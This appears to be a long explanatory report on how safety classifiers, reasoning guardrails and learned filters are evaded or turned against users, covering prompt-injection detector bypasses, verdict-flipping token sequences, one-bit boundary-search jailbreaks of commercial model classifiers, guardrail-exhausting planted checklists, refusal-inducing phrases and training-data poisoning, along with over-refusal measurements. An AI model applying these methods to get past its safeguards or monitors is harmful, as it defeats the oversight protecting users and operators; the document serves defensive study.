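A typical safety classifier avoids the weakness of known-answer detection because it only scores text and does not follow instructions. To get past it, an attacker needs a text that scores below the threshold and still does harm. To find such a text, the attacker can look for patterns the classifier learned from its training data, or submit texts repeatedly and learn from the verdicts.

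### Training and the choice of a threshold

Developers train a classifier on example texts labeled harmless or attack. The classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and training adjusts its weights so that harmless texts score closer to 0 and attacks closer to 1. Nasr and colleagues describe PIGuard, ProtectAI and Meta's PromptGuard as variations on this method. For each, developers started with a small BERT-type model, which reads text but doesn't write it, and trained it on both ordinary prompts and known attacks.

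The operator then chooses a threshold, often the score that only 1% of a large sample of harmless texts exceed. On a service that handles a million requests a day, nearly all legitimate, this threshold would wrongly block about 10,000 requests a day. If 100 of the million requests are attacks and the classifier catches 95 of them, fewer than one block in 100 stops an attack.

A higher threshold would block fewer harmless texts, but how many more attacks it would miss depends on how much the scores of harmless texts and attacks overlap. Suppose the scores of harmless texts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of attacks follow the same curve centered on 3.

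| False positive rate | Threshold | Wrongful blocks per million requests | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 100,000 | 95.7% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 10,000 | 75.0% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 1,000 | 46.4% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 100 | 23.6% |

Very low false positive rates are also hard to measure. In a sample of 10,000 harmless texts, only one should exceed a threshold set for 0.01%, so the operator would be choosing the threshold based on a single text. Agents make the problem worse because they read many texts for each task. If a filter with a 1% false positive rate checks 50 harmless tool results, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 40% chance of flagging at least one.

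An operator can tolerate more false positives when a flag leads to a review instead of a block. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a check of this kind that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each response, Claude follows a short added instruction to assess the conversation and state whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a person should look at it. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both checks missed. Zhang and colleagues also report that the method uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

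### Finding a limit by asking

Imagine a parcel machine with a secret weight limit somewhere between 0 and 1,024 grams. It shows a green light for a parcel within the limit and a red light for one above it. A curious customer tries a parcel of 512 grams. If the light is green, the limit is in the upper half of the range, so the next parcel weighs 768 grams. If it is red, the next weighs 256 grams. Each answer halves the range, and after ten answers the customer knows the limit to within one gram, or about one part in a thousand. In general, $n$ answers shrink a range of width $W$ to

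$$\frac{W}{2^n}$$

and twenty answers would locate the limit to within about a thousandth of a gram.

Making the lights unreliable only slows the customer down. If each light has a 10% chance of being wrong, the customer can test every weight five times and go by the majority, which is wrong less than 1% of the time. The search then takes 50 parcels and has about a 92% chance of getting all ten steps right.

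Each light gives the customer at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. A filter's verdict has the same limit but usually gives an attacker far less. A parcel can only get heavier or lighter, but an attacker can change a text in many ways without knowing which of them lower its score. If the text starts far above the threshold, nearly every small change leaves it blocked. When the filter blocks 999 of every 1,000 variations, the average verdict provides only about 0.01 bits. The attacker also has to keep the text harmful, which rules out the easiest ways to lower the score. Searches against real classifiers therefore take many more than ten queries.

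### Scores, verdicts and copies

Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers by what they can observe. The weakest attacker sees only the final output, such as a verdict. A stronger one also sees scores, and the strongest has full access to the model's weights and internal calculations.

If a filter returns a score as well as a verdict, the main benefit to an attacker is being able to see progress before any text gets through. If a change lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.95, the filter still blocks the text, but the attacker knows to keep the change. With only a verdict, that change would look the same as one that did nothing.

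An attacker with a copy of the classifier can use its weights to calculate how small changes to the text would affect the score, instead of guessing. The attacker can also test as many texts as computing power allows without the failed attempts appearing in the operator's logs. Someone who can only query a live service has to send it every attempt, so the operator can count the failures.

More feedback does not always make an attack more effective. The automated attacker in AutoDojo did slightly worse when it could see PIGuard's scores.

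### Injections that look like office business

Nasr and colleagues gave their automated search the score and the verdict after each attempt. They tested it against PIGuard, ProtectAI, PromptGuard and Google's proprietary Model Armor. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the attacks succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and more than 90% of the time against each of the others. But PIGuard also interfered heavily with legitimate tasks in AutoDojo. Human competitors found 123 successful injections in the strictest setting, and hundreds across all the detectors.

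Many of the successful texts did not look like attacks. One that got past ProtectAI resembled an office notice. It said a new company policy on recording calendar changes required deleting a certain file. A classifier that reads only this text cannot determine whether the company has such a policy. Genuine notices about procedures would probably get similar scores, so a threshold low enough to catch the fake notice would also block many of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the detectors could not flag such texts without significantly more false positives, and the detectors' false positive rates were already higher than those of the other defenses.

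In the bell-curve example, writing this way moves the attacks' average score from 3 toward 0. If it reaches 0, attacks and harmless texts have the same distribution of scores, and a threshold with a 1% false positive rate catches only 1% of attacks. No other threshold would separate the two groups better. The classifier would need more information, such as the user's request or the sender's identity.

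Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks.

### Learning from surface features

A classifier can do well in training without learning what makes a text malicious. Suppose that 95% of the attacks in a training set contain the word "ignore", and only 1% of the harmless texts do. If the set has as many attacks as harmless texts, a rule that checks for the word is right 97% of the time. The classifier can learn this rule because it lowers the training error. But the rule will block a harmless email asking a colleague to ignore a duplicate invoice, and pass any attack that avoids the word.

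In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that a defense learns a surface feature whenever that feature predicts the label better than the writer's intent does. In many training sets, the attacks appear late in the prompt, repeat a few stock phrases or cover few subjects. They looked for errors caused by each of these patterns in five filters and in two defenses, StruQ and SecAlign, that train the main model to resist injections.

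The filter test compared 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks with 3,978 ordinary harmless prompts. The 113 prompts were also retested with the suspicious words removed. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each filter blocked.

| Filter | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with suspicious words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
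| LakeraGuard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

Li and colleagues report that inserting a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%. That figure overstates the effect because it compares two different sets of prompts. The removal test is fairer because it changes only the words. Removing them cut ProtectAI's rate by 30 percentage points, so the words caused most of the gap between the two sets. For LakeraGuard, it cut the rate by only 11 points of a 49-point gap. Something else about the 113 prompts, perhaps their subject or style, must account for the rest. Lakera's own benchmark also supplied three quarters of the ordinary prompts, which may have made its filter look more accurate on them. FMOPS and Deepset blocked about two thirds of ordinary prompts, so few operators could use them at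 these settings.

Evidence that position matters comes from tests of StruQ and SecAlign in which Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. Llama-3 trained with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the original model. Mistral trained with SecAlign refused 1.1% of the first questions and 89.6% of the second. Part of this behavior may be intended, though it still fails a user who has two legitimate questions. Both defenses train a model to ignore instructions that appear in the data after the real request, and a second question can look like one.

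The evidence on unfamiliar subjects is weaker. The trained models answered fewer exam questions correctly, but Li and colleagues did not compare familiar subjects with unfamiliar ones, so the training may have made the models worse at answering questions in general.

### Short sequences that flip a verdict

A classifier that associates some words with attacks may associate others with harmless text. In *EchoGram*, Schulz and Yeung (2025) used both associations to change verdicts. They work at HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, and one of their examples comes from an older version of the company's own classifier. That classifier passed a simple injection when they added a short, meaningless string to the end.

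They trace the flaw to how developers assemble training data. Harmless examples often come from the collections used to train language models, while attacks often come from hacking competitions and public lists of jailbreaks. Developers commonly label a whole collection as harmless or malicious. The collections differ in vocabulary for reasons unrelated to safety, so some token sequences are much more common under one label, and a classifier can learn to treat them as evidence for that label.

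These sequences are often nonsense. They change the filter's verdict, but the main model tends to ignore them and process the attack as it would have without them. This is evasion by the on-and-off test, because the added string helps the attack only by getting it past the filter.

Schulz and Yeung demonstrated the technique on a commercial injection detector and on Qwen3Guard, an open model that rates prompts as safe, controversial or unsafe. On the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, single tokens changed only some verdicts, but combinations of tokens were much more effective. The same combinations also worked on a version nearly seven times as large. Schulz and Yeung suggest that the cause is training, not model size, which is plausible if the two versions were trained on similar data. If so, an attacker could use a public classifier to prepare an attack on a related private one.

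Schulz and Yeung applied the technique in reverse, working triggering tokens into harmless, natural-looking questions so that an open-source classifier flagged them as attacks. An attacker could use such text to flood a security team with false alarms.

Li and colleagues give examples of sequences that flip a classifier's verdict but no overall success rates, so it is unclear how often such sequences work. They suggest that the flaw extends to the filters protecting GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, but they did not test those filters. Removing the known sequences would not fix the problem, because the same imbalance in the training data could produce many more. They propose adding harmless training examples that look like attacks, which should weaken associations that have nothing to do with intent. They leave open how this would affect the detection of real attacks.

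### One bit at a time

The classifiers that guard the leading commercial models are much harder to fool. In a public contest with rewards of up to $15,000, participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with biological weapons and similar dangers. In more than 300,000 conversations, they found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on a whole range of forbidden questions.

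Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute have since automated the search. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes their attacks on the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier on GPT-5, as they stood in November 2025. From each query, their program got one bit of information, which was whether the system had flagged the text. It had no access to scores or to a copy of any of the classifiers.

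The search took about 660,000 queries and cost $330 against Constitutional Classifiers, and took about 800,000 queries and cost $210 against GPT-5's classifier. Even if every verdict had revealed a full bit, 660,000 verdicts would total only about 80 kilobytes. These query counts are high but not extraordinary for an automated attack. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimize one 20-token string, and it needs a copy of the model.

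The attacks also worked on questions that the search had not used. Davies and colleagues tested them on such questions about biological misuse and graded each answer by how many specific technical details it contained. On Claude, the average grade for non-empty answers rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% when the researchers added simple techniques such as asking again. On GPT-5, it rose from 0% to 75.6%.

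The program attacked only the classifiers. To overcome the models' own refusals, the researchers used a jailbreak that people had already found. The $330 doesn't include the months of expert work spent developing the method, and Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. The researchers also used accounts exempt from bans, and they expect that an ordinary account would have been banned after repeated flags.

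The researchers withheld important details of the method and told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack at least six weeks before publication. Both companies reproduced it with them and began working on mitigations.

### Watching many requests together

Davies and colleagues doubt that any filter that judges each conversation separately can fully prevent such attacks. They advise developers to monitor requests in batches, because a search that needs hundreds of thousands of queries triggers many flags.

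If half of the 660,000 queries were flagged and the provider closed each account after 100 flags, the attacker would need about 3,300 accounts to finish the search. At the actual query prices, buying and verifying those accounts would probably cost much more than the queries. Each verdict would therefore cost the attacker more, though it would still reveal as much.

A fixed limit on total flags would eventually catch innocent users too. A user who sends 50 harmless requests a day to a filter with a 1% false positive rate collects about 15 flags a month, and would reach 100 in less than seven months. The provider can avoid this by limiting the rate of flags instead. If it suspends any account with ten or more flags in its latest 100 requests, an attacker with half of all queries flagged will almost certainly be caught. For a user with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, the chance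 of ten or more flags in a given 100 requests is less than one in ten million.

However, errors are rarely independent. Filters such as those in PIDS-Bench wrongly block some subjects far more often than others, and a biologist or security researcher may ask about those subjects all day. If the filter wrongly flags 10% of that person's requests, the same rule would suspend the account more often than not. A provider would need a person to review the account, or other evidence of a search, such as long runs of nearly identical texts.

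An attacker can also spread the queries over many accounts so that no account sends them at a suspicious rate. The provider then has to link the accounts by what they send or how they pay. This kind of monitoring can't detect a search run on a copy of the classifier, because only the finished attack reaches the service.

### Deployed classifiers in 2026

Anthropic's changes to the filters on Claude Fable 5 show how a developer adjusts for missed attacks and false positives in turn. In July 2026 the company added a classifier aimed at a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and gives little indication of how the classifier would do against an attacker who adapted to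 it. Montti (2026) reported the same day, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, that the classifier may also produce false positives.

Five weeks later, Anthropic relaxed the model's biology filters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the change, meant to reduce false positives, cut biology blocks by about 85%. The filters continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also be used to cause harm. If the aim was to restore legitimate use, the size of the cut suggests that most of the earlier blocks had stopped harmless requests, though the figure covers blocks of every kind.

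By November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

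A more capable model needs a classifier that misses fewer attacks, because each missed attack can do more harm. If a new model makes a successful attack ten times as harmful, the miss rate has to fall to a tenth of what it was to keep the expected harm the same. In the bell-curve example, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate misses 25% of attacks. Lowering the threshold until it missed only 2.5% would raise the false positive rate to about 15%, or 150,000 wrongful blocks per million harmless requests. Few services could accept that, so the developer needs a classifier that better separates attacks from harmless requests before it releases the model.

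## Forcing false alarms and corrupting what a filter learns

An attacker can deliberately cause false positives, as Schulz and Yeung did with harmless questions. The attacker can get a victim's legitimate requests refused by planting text that will be sent with them or by corrupting the data the filter learns from.

### Text that gets a victim's requests refused

Many programs that use a language model insert the user's words into a template, a fixed text stored in a settings file. An attacker might add a phrase to the template by exploiting a software flaw or persuading the user to download a tampered copy. The phrase then goes out with every request, so a filter that judges the whole request may refuse them all. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025; first posted in October 2024) measured how often this attack works.

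An openly harmful sentence would trigger the filter, but anyone who opened the settings file would notice it. To disguise the sentence, the researchers' program repeatedly swaps or deletes tokens, favoring versions that still trigger the filter but are shorter and further from the original in meaning. The result is a phrase of about 40 characters that means little to a human reader.

The table gives the percentage of harmless requests that each system refused once the phrase was in place. The GPT models have no separate filter in these tests, so their figures are for the models' own refusals.

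| System | Attacker has the weights, phrase at the end | Attacker has the weights, phrase at a random point | Attacker can only send queries, phrase at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3 | 53.5 | not tested |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2 | 79.6 | not tested |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8 | 83.5 | 85.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | not tested | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 15.5 |

Meta's Llama Guard classifiers became easier to trigger with each version, at least when an adversarial phrase could appear anywhere in the request. Phrases made for Llama Guard 3 also triggered Llama Guard 2 in 65.8% of cases, but GPT-4o in only 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's reasoning protects it. This explanation is doubtful because they did not test it and GPT-4o does not normally reason at length before it answers.

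They also tried corrupting the model through fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples. After fine-tuning on ten examples of a harmless request followed by a refusal, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of harmless requests. In a second version, 20 examples trained the model to refuse only requests containing a specific ordinary-looking sentence, and GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of the requests that contained it. The paper's introduction calls this universal denial, but the 77.8% figure covers only requests with the trigger sentence. GPT-4o refused 2.3% of requests in the first test and 12.5% in the second.

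Two existing jailbreak defenses made the inserted phrases less effective, but they also made the filters much less accurate. With these defenses, the filters caught fewer than 30% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless ones.

The inserted phrase is a limited threat because an attacker who can edit a victim's template could usually do something worse. Its main advantage for the attacker is that the victim may blame an overcautious filter. The attack ends once someone finds the phrase and deletes it.

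### Keeping a guardrail busy

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) describes an attack that no longer needs access to the victim's machine. The attacker only has to publish a web page, file or message that an agent will later read. The attack targets reasoning guardrails, which are language models that check each action an agent proposes. The guardrail reads the user's task, the outside data and the proposed action, writes an analysis, and then decides whether to allow or block the action. The agent has to wait for this decision, so an attacker can stop the agent by making the analysis very long.

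Earlier attacks of this kind tried to distract a model with a hard puzzle or an optimized string. They barely affect a guardrail, which treats a puzzle as more data to inspect. Zhou and colleagues instead wrote text that resembles a safety checklist. Guardrails usually work through a list of risks, and they tend to treat the planted list as part of their own analysis and fill in every item. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, six earlier attacks lengthened the analysis by 20% at most, while the new attack made it about 28 times as long.

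The researchers optimized their text on one small open guardrail model. The same text also worked on seven other models, including closed ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and made their analyses 13 to 63 times as long.

They then tried versions of the attack on working agents. On ten shopping tasks, a web agent's average wait for each check rose from 1.3 to 35 seconds. In a system of several cooperating agents, text planted in a tool's output made checks take about 10 times as long on average. The paper's headline figure of 148 times is the single worst case in that system, a check that took more than 12 minutes. The effect also varied by subject, from 12.3 times as many tokens on healthcare tasks to 1.3 times on legal ones. When the agents shared one guardrail, the harmless ones waited about two minutes behind the agent that had read the planted text.

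The attack can do damage for longer against a coding agent, because a poisoned file stays in the project and affects every later session that reads it. Zhou and colleagues calculate that a planted README file would increase the time the guardrail spends on one coding task from about two minutes to nearly an hour. The same text also caused false positives. The guardrail rated none of the agent's actions as high risk without the text, but adding it gave some legitimate actions medium or high ratings that could block them.

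An input filter in front of the guardrail did not help. ProtectAI's injection classifier gave the planted text an attack probability below 0.1%, compared with about 100% for familiar injections. The classifier is designed to detect attempts to take over the model, but this text reads like safety documentation. Zhou and colleagues expect perplexity filters to miss it too because it is fluent, but they don't report testing one.

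They also argue that a more capable guardrail would be more vulnerable because it would follow the planted checklist more faithfully. Their results are mixed. In the web test, the attack multiplied checking time by 27.6 on GPT-4o-mini but by only 6.9 on DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoner. This may be partly because DeepSeek-R1 writes long analyses anyway, which leaves less room for a large multiple.

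### Failing open and failing closed

The obvious remedy is a hard limit on the guardrail's time or output, which requires a rule for checks that reach the limit without a verdict. The system can fail open, letting the action through, or fail closed, stopping it. Zhou and colleagues tried both on the shopping tasks with a 30-second limit.

| | Fail open | Fail closed |
|---|---|---|
| Result of an unfinished check | The action goes ahead | The action stops |
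| Who is harmed | The user, if the action serves an attacker, and anyone else whose money or data the agent can reach | The user whose legitimate task stops, and anyone who depends on the result |
| In the shopping tests | 17 checks timed out, and the agent submitted a payment without review | The system blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the agent finished 3 of 10 tasks |

The agent finished five of ten tasks with no attack, and six under attack when the system failed open. The difference could be chance, but Zhou and colleagues note that a guardrail that never finishes also raises no false alarms. The unreviewed payment was part of the user's own task, so nobody lost money in the test. In the system of cooperating agents, however, the exhausted guardrail passed malicious content that it would normally have blocked. An attacker could therefore plant the harmful instruction in a second text and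 use the first to get it past the check.

An operator can choose between the two by comparing costs. Let $q$ be the probability that an action is harmful, given that its check timed out. Let $H$ be the cost of a harmful action and $C$ the cost of stopping a legitimate one. Failing closed is cheaper when

$$qH > (1-q)C$$

If a fraudulent payment costs $500 and a wrongly stopped one costs $5 of the user's time, the system should fail closed whenever $q$ is above about 1%. For an action that could do only $10 of harm, it should fail open until $q$ reaches a third, so using one rule for every action is wasteful. Estimating $q$ is harder. Most timeouts in ordinary use come from slow servers and involve harmless actions, but an attacker can cause a timeout just when the harmful action comes, and an estimate of $q$ from past records would then be far too low.

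A guardrail that answers briefly might avoid the choice. ShieldAgent, a guardrail for agents that operate a desktop computer, runs three checks on each action and normally ends each check after about 170 tokens. Zhou and colleagues made it produce 18 times as much text, but only by forcing it to keep writing past the point where it would have stopped, which requires control over the guardrail's software that their own description of the attacker rules out. This suggests that training a guardrail to stop early protects it, although a short analysis may catch fewer subtle attacks.

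### A browser filter that disabled legitimate scripts

Web browsers had a similar sequence of problems a decade earlier. In one form of cross-site scripting, or XSS, an attacker hides a script inside a link to a trusted site. A vulnerable site copies the script into the page it returns, and the visitor's browser runs it as if the site had written it. Google added a filter against this to its Chrome browser in 2010. According to the filter's design page, The Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor*, it compared the scripts in each page with the request the browser had just sent. It disabled any script that appeared in both, on the assumption that the site had copied it from the request.

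The filter could not check that assumption. An attacker could pick a script that a page always contained and put a copy of it in the request. The filter would find the match and disable the page's own script, while the rest of the page kept working. If the disabled script protected the user, the attacker had used the filter to remove that protection.

From version 57, Chrome blocked the whole page instead. This stopped attackers from removing single scripts, but a block could still reveal some of the page's text. An attacker's site could repeatedly load a page from another site, each time with a different guess about its text. A block meant that the guess was right. The Chromium Projects report fixes for most, but not all, known ways to detect a block.

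Google engineers gave up on the filter in 2019. Sepez (2019), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, wrote that there were many ways around it, that it broke some legitimate sites, and that it leaked information between sites in ways that were hard to fix. Sepez added, "Once detected, there's nothing good to do", the same difficulty as choosing between failing open and failing closed. Chrome disabled the filter that August, and Medley, in *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 78*, announced the removal to web developers, citing the leaks and the known bypasses. Neither notice mentions the disabling of legitimate scripts, so that flaw was at most an indirect cause. Apple's browser engine kept its version longer, but Fulgham (2021), in *Intent to Remove*, announced plans to drop it because the upkeep far outweighed a benefit that was small and "perhaps nonexistent".

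### Teaching a spam filter to block real mail

Apart from the poisoned fine-tuning, the attacks so far leave the filter's rule unchanged. A filter that keeps learning from new data is vulnerable to a slower attack, in which the attacker supplies some of that data. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this attack on SpamBayes, a popular filter that learned from its users' mail.

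SpamBayes scores each word by comparing how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. If a share $s$ of spam messages and a share $h$ of legitimate messages contain the word, its raw score is

$$\frac{s}{s+h}$$

A score near 1 means the word is typical of spam. The filter slightly adjusts the scores of rare words, then combines the scores of the most informative words in a message into an overall score.

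The attacker sends spam stuffed with words that occur in ordinary mail, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam. In a mailbox with 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that occurs in 1 spam message and 20 legitimate ones has a spam score of 0.05. After the filter learns from 101 attack messages containing the word, the word occurs in 102 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.83. The score of a more common word, one that occurs in 20 spam and 500 legitimate messages, rises only from 0.04 to 0.19. Since the attack messages can contain a whole dictionary, they can raise the scores of nearly all words at once.

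The filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail when attack messages made up 1% of the training set and used a list of 90,000 words taken from online discussion groups. Nelson and colleagues judged the filter unusable at that point. The 1% figure is a little misleading because the messages were very long. At 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail, and a simple length limit might have caught them.

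A more selective attack targets a single message. A dishonest contractor could send a customer spam full of a rival's name and products so that the filter blocks the rival's bid. Nelson and colleagues simulated this with 300 attack messages against a mailbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the filter changed its classification for 60% of the targets.

The idea had precedents. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes tests from 2004 in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam. The share of flagged messages that were actually spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Nelson and colleagues also describe an attack by Chung and Mok on a program that writes rules for blocking computer worms. The attacker first behaves suspiciously to trigger the program, then sends traffic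 that looks legitimate, so the program writes rules that block legitimate traffic.

Nelson and colleagues tried two defenses. The first trains the filter with and without each new message and rejects any message that makes it noticeably worse at classifying known mail. In a small test, this rejected every dictionary-attack message and no ordinary spam. It failed against the selective attack because that attack affects how the filter classifies a message that has not arrived yet. The second defense resets the thresholds after each round of training. This stopped the filter from marking legitimate mail as spam but made it label almost all real spam "unsure".

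### How planted data moves an average

Another way to protect training data, called data sanitization, is to discard whatever looks unusual before the filter learns from it. Sanitization is itself a filter, and it usually learns what is normal from the same data it is meant to clean.

Suppose a sanitizer discards any message whose length differs from the average by more than 50 words. Harmless messages average 100 words, so it accepts lengths from 50 to 150. An attacker adds messages of exactly 150 words, which just pass. Adding 30 of them to 1,000 harmless messages raises the average to 101.5. Adding 300 raises it to 111.5, and the sanitizer then accepts lengths from about 62 to 162. It now lets in a 160-word attack message and rejects a harmless 55-word one, so the planted messages also cause false positives.

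The attacker can repeat this each time the sanitizer recalculates its average, always writing to the new limit. But the gain levels off. If there are $\epsilon$ planted messages for each harmless one, and the limit is a distance $r$ from the average, then one round moves the average by

$$\frac{\epsilon r}{1+\epsilon}$$

and any number of rounds moves it by less than $\epsilon r$, provided the harmless messages in the average stay the same. That is 15 words for 300 planted messages and only 1.5 for 30. An attacker who supplies a small share of the data can barely move an average, as long as every planted point has to pass the test.

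### Poison that looks normal

An attacker may not need to move the average. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested attacks in which planted points equaled 3% of the clean data. They ran each attack separately against five sanitizers, each of which removed the most unusual 5% of each class. The first discarded points far from the average of their class (spam or legitimate mail, for example), and the second measured that distance only along the line between the two class averages. The third discarded points far from their nearest neighbors, the fourth discarded points that a first version of the model fitted badly, and the fifth discarded points that did not follow the main patterns in the data.

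The attacks combined two methods. The first placed the planted points close together. A point with several near neighbors doesn't look isolated, even if the whole group is far from everything else, and a model is more likely to fit a cluster than a single stray point. The researchers prove that, for the common types of classifier they studied, two distinct points copied many times can do as much damage as any larger set of distinct points. Clustering does not get points past sanitizers based on averages, so the second method searched for the most damaging position inside the region those sanitizers accept.

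The attacks raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%, whichever sanitizer was in use. They had much less effect on two image classifiers. The error rate of one rose from about 1% to 8%, and that of the other, which distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, hardly changed.

Moving the averages did help against that second image classifier when the planted points equaled 30% of the clean data. An attack that treated the averages as fixed added 1.1 percentage points to the classifier's error rate, but the same attack added 7.5 points when it accounted for how the planted data moved the averages. An earlier, specialized attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, designed to move the averages, had added 39 points.

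Koh and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training method. They also assumed that nobody looks at the data, and each planted text was only a list of word counts that might not form a sentence. A real attacker would probably do worse. Even so, sanitizers that had stopped every earlier attack the researchers tried failed against attacks designed to evade them.

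### Firewall rules learned from live traffic

How much poisoned data an attacker needs depends on the learning rule, and some rules are far more fragile than taking an average. *WAPP* (September 2026) studies website firewalls that learn what normal input looks like. For each field of a form, the firewall works out which lengths and characters legitimate visitors use, then blocks everything else. This can stop attacks that nobody has seen before. But the firewall learns from live traffic, so if an attack gets past the existing defenses during the learning period, the firewall treats it as an example of normal input.

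On the username field of a test site, rules learned from clean traffic blocked all ten test attacks. When 0.2% of the training traffic was malicious, the rules let through 17% of the attacks on average. That rose to half at 0.5% and all of them at 1%. The training set had 990 legitimate requests, so 0.2% was two requests and 1% was ten. A single example can change a rule that accepts every character in its training data, whereas two requests would hardly affect an average. A free-text comment field was unsafe even when the training traffic was clean, because ordinary comments contain some of the punctuation that attacks need.

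The paper's own system, also called WAPP, screens the traffic before learning from it. It ignores requests that other defenses flagged or that the site rejected. It writes no rule for a field until it has at least 50 requests from 50 different internet addresses, and it ignores patterns that last less than 12 hours. Most importantly, it allows a special character only if the character occurs in at least 90% of that field's values. On a test set with 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned requests, the checks together cut the share of attacks admitted from 35% to 9%, and the share of rules that admitted at least one attack from 73% to 11%.

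In the adaptive test, an attacker who knew about two of these checks tried to get one forbidden character accepted by spreading the poison over 60 addresses and more than 12 hours. The character never appeared in more than 50% of the values in any of the 20 variations, so the 90% rule kept it out. The paper warns that this result covers only the checks it tested. If legitimate users never type the character, an attacker would need to plant nine values for each legitimate one to beat the 90% rule directly.

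Removing a character from the allowed set would take far fewer values than adding one. Every legitimate comment in one of the tests contained a space. If slightly more than 10% of all the values had no space, the frequency of spaces would fall below 90%, and the firewall would start to block ordinary comments. The adaptive test covered only adding a character, so it gives no evidence about this attack.

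The 90% rule blocks many legitimate users even when nobody attacks it. In the tests with poisoned traffic, the full system admitted no attacks on either field, but it also blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and all 15 legitimate comments. With the requirement lowered to 10%, the firewall accepted all 43 legitimate usernames in a separate test and still blocked all 13 real attacks. But that test used no poisoned traffic, and a character that an adaptive attacker had pushed into half the values would easily pass a 10% rule. *WAPP* recommends that a person review the rules for free-text fields and allow extra characters one at a time.

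## Trusted domains and security services used as the route

An allow-list is a filter that passes only what comes from a listed source or goes to a listed destination. It doesn't examine the text, so rewording doesn't help an attacker. It also seems to follow MITRE's advice to accept only what fits a strict specification. But a typical entry approves a whole web domain, and a large domain offers many functions, some of which will relay material from strangers.

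An attacker who can act through a service on an allow-list inherits that service's approval. Similarly, if a firm's mailroom X-rays every parcel except those from its own branch offices, a stranger can avoid the X-ray by mailing a parcel to a branch and getting the clerk there to forward it.

An attack that uses a forwarding service is laundering in the strict sense if the service is a safeguard, because the attack benefits from that safeguard. If the service is an ordinary one, the attack is evasion by the on-and-off test, because removing the allow-list would only make the attack easier.

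### Phishing links in a security company's wrapper

Some email-security companies rewrite the links in their customers' mail to point to the company's own domain, a practice called link wrapping. A click then goes to a scanning service, which blocks the destination if it is a known threat and otherwise sends the person there. The check happens when the person clicks, by which time the company may know more about the destination than it did when the message arrived.

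A link-wrapping service wraps a link because the message passed through its system, not because anyone has judged the link safe. Cloudflare's *Attackers abusing Proofpoint & Intermedia link wrapping to deliver phishing payloads* (2025) describes criminals who exploited this in June and July 2025. They broke into email accounts at organizations that used Proofpoint's or Intermedia's wrapping, and used the accounts to get malicious links wrapped. They then sent the wrapped links in fake voicemail notices and fake shared documents, many of which led to imitation Microsoft login pages.

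Wrapping replaced the link's original domain with a security company's, which gave filters that check domain reputation no basis for blocking it. This launders the link, to use Cloudflare's word. Cloudflare also says people are much more likely to click on a wrapped link, which is plausible, but it offers no measurement. The losses it quotes are for email fraud in general.

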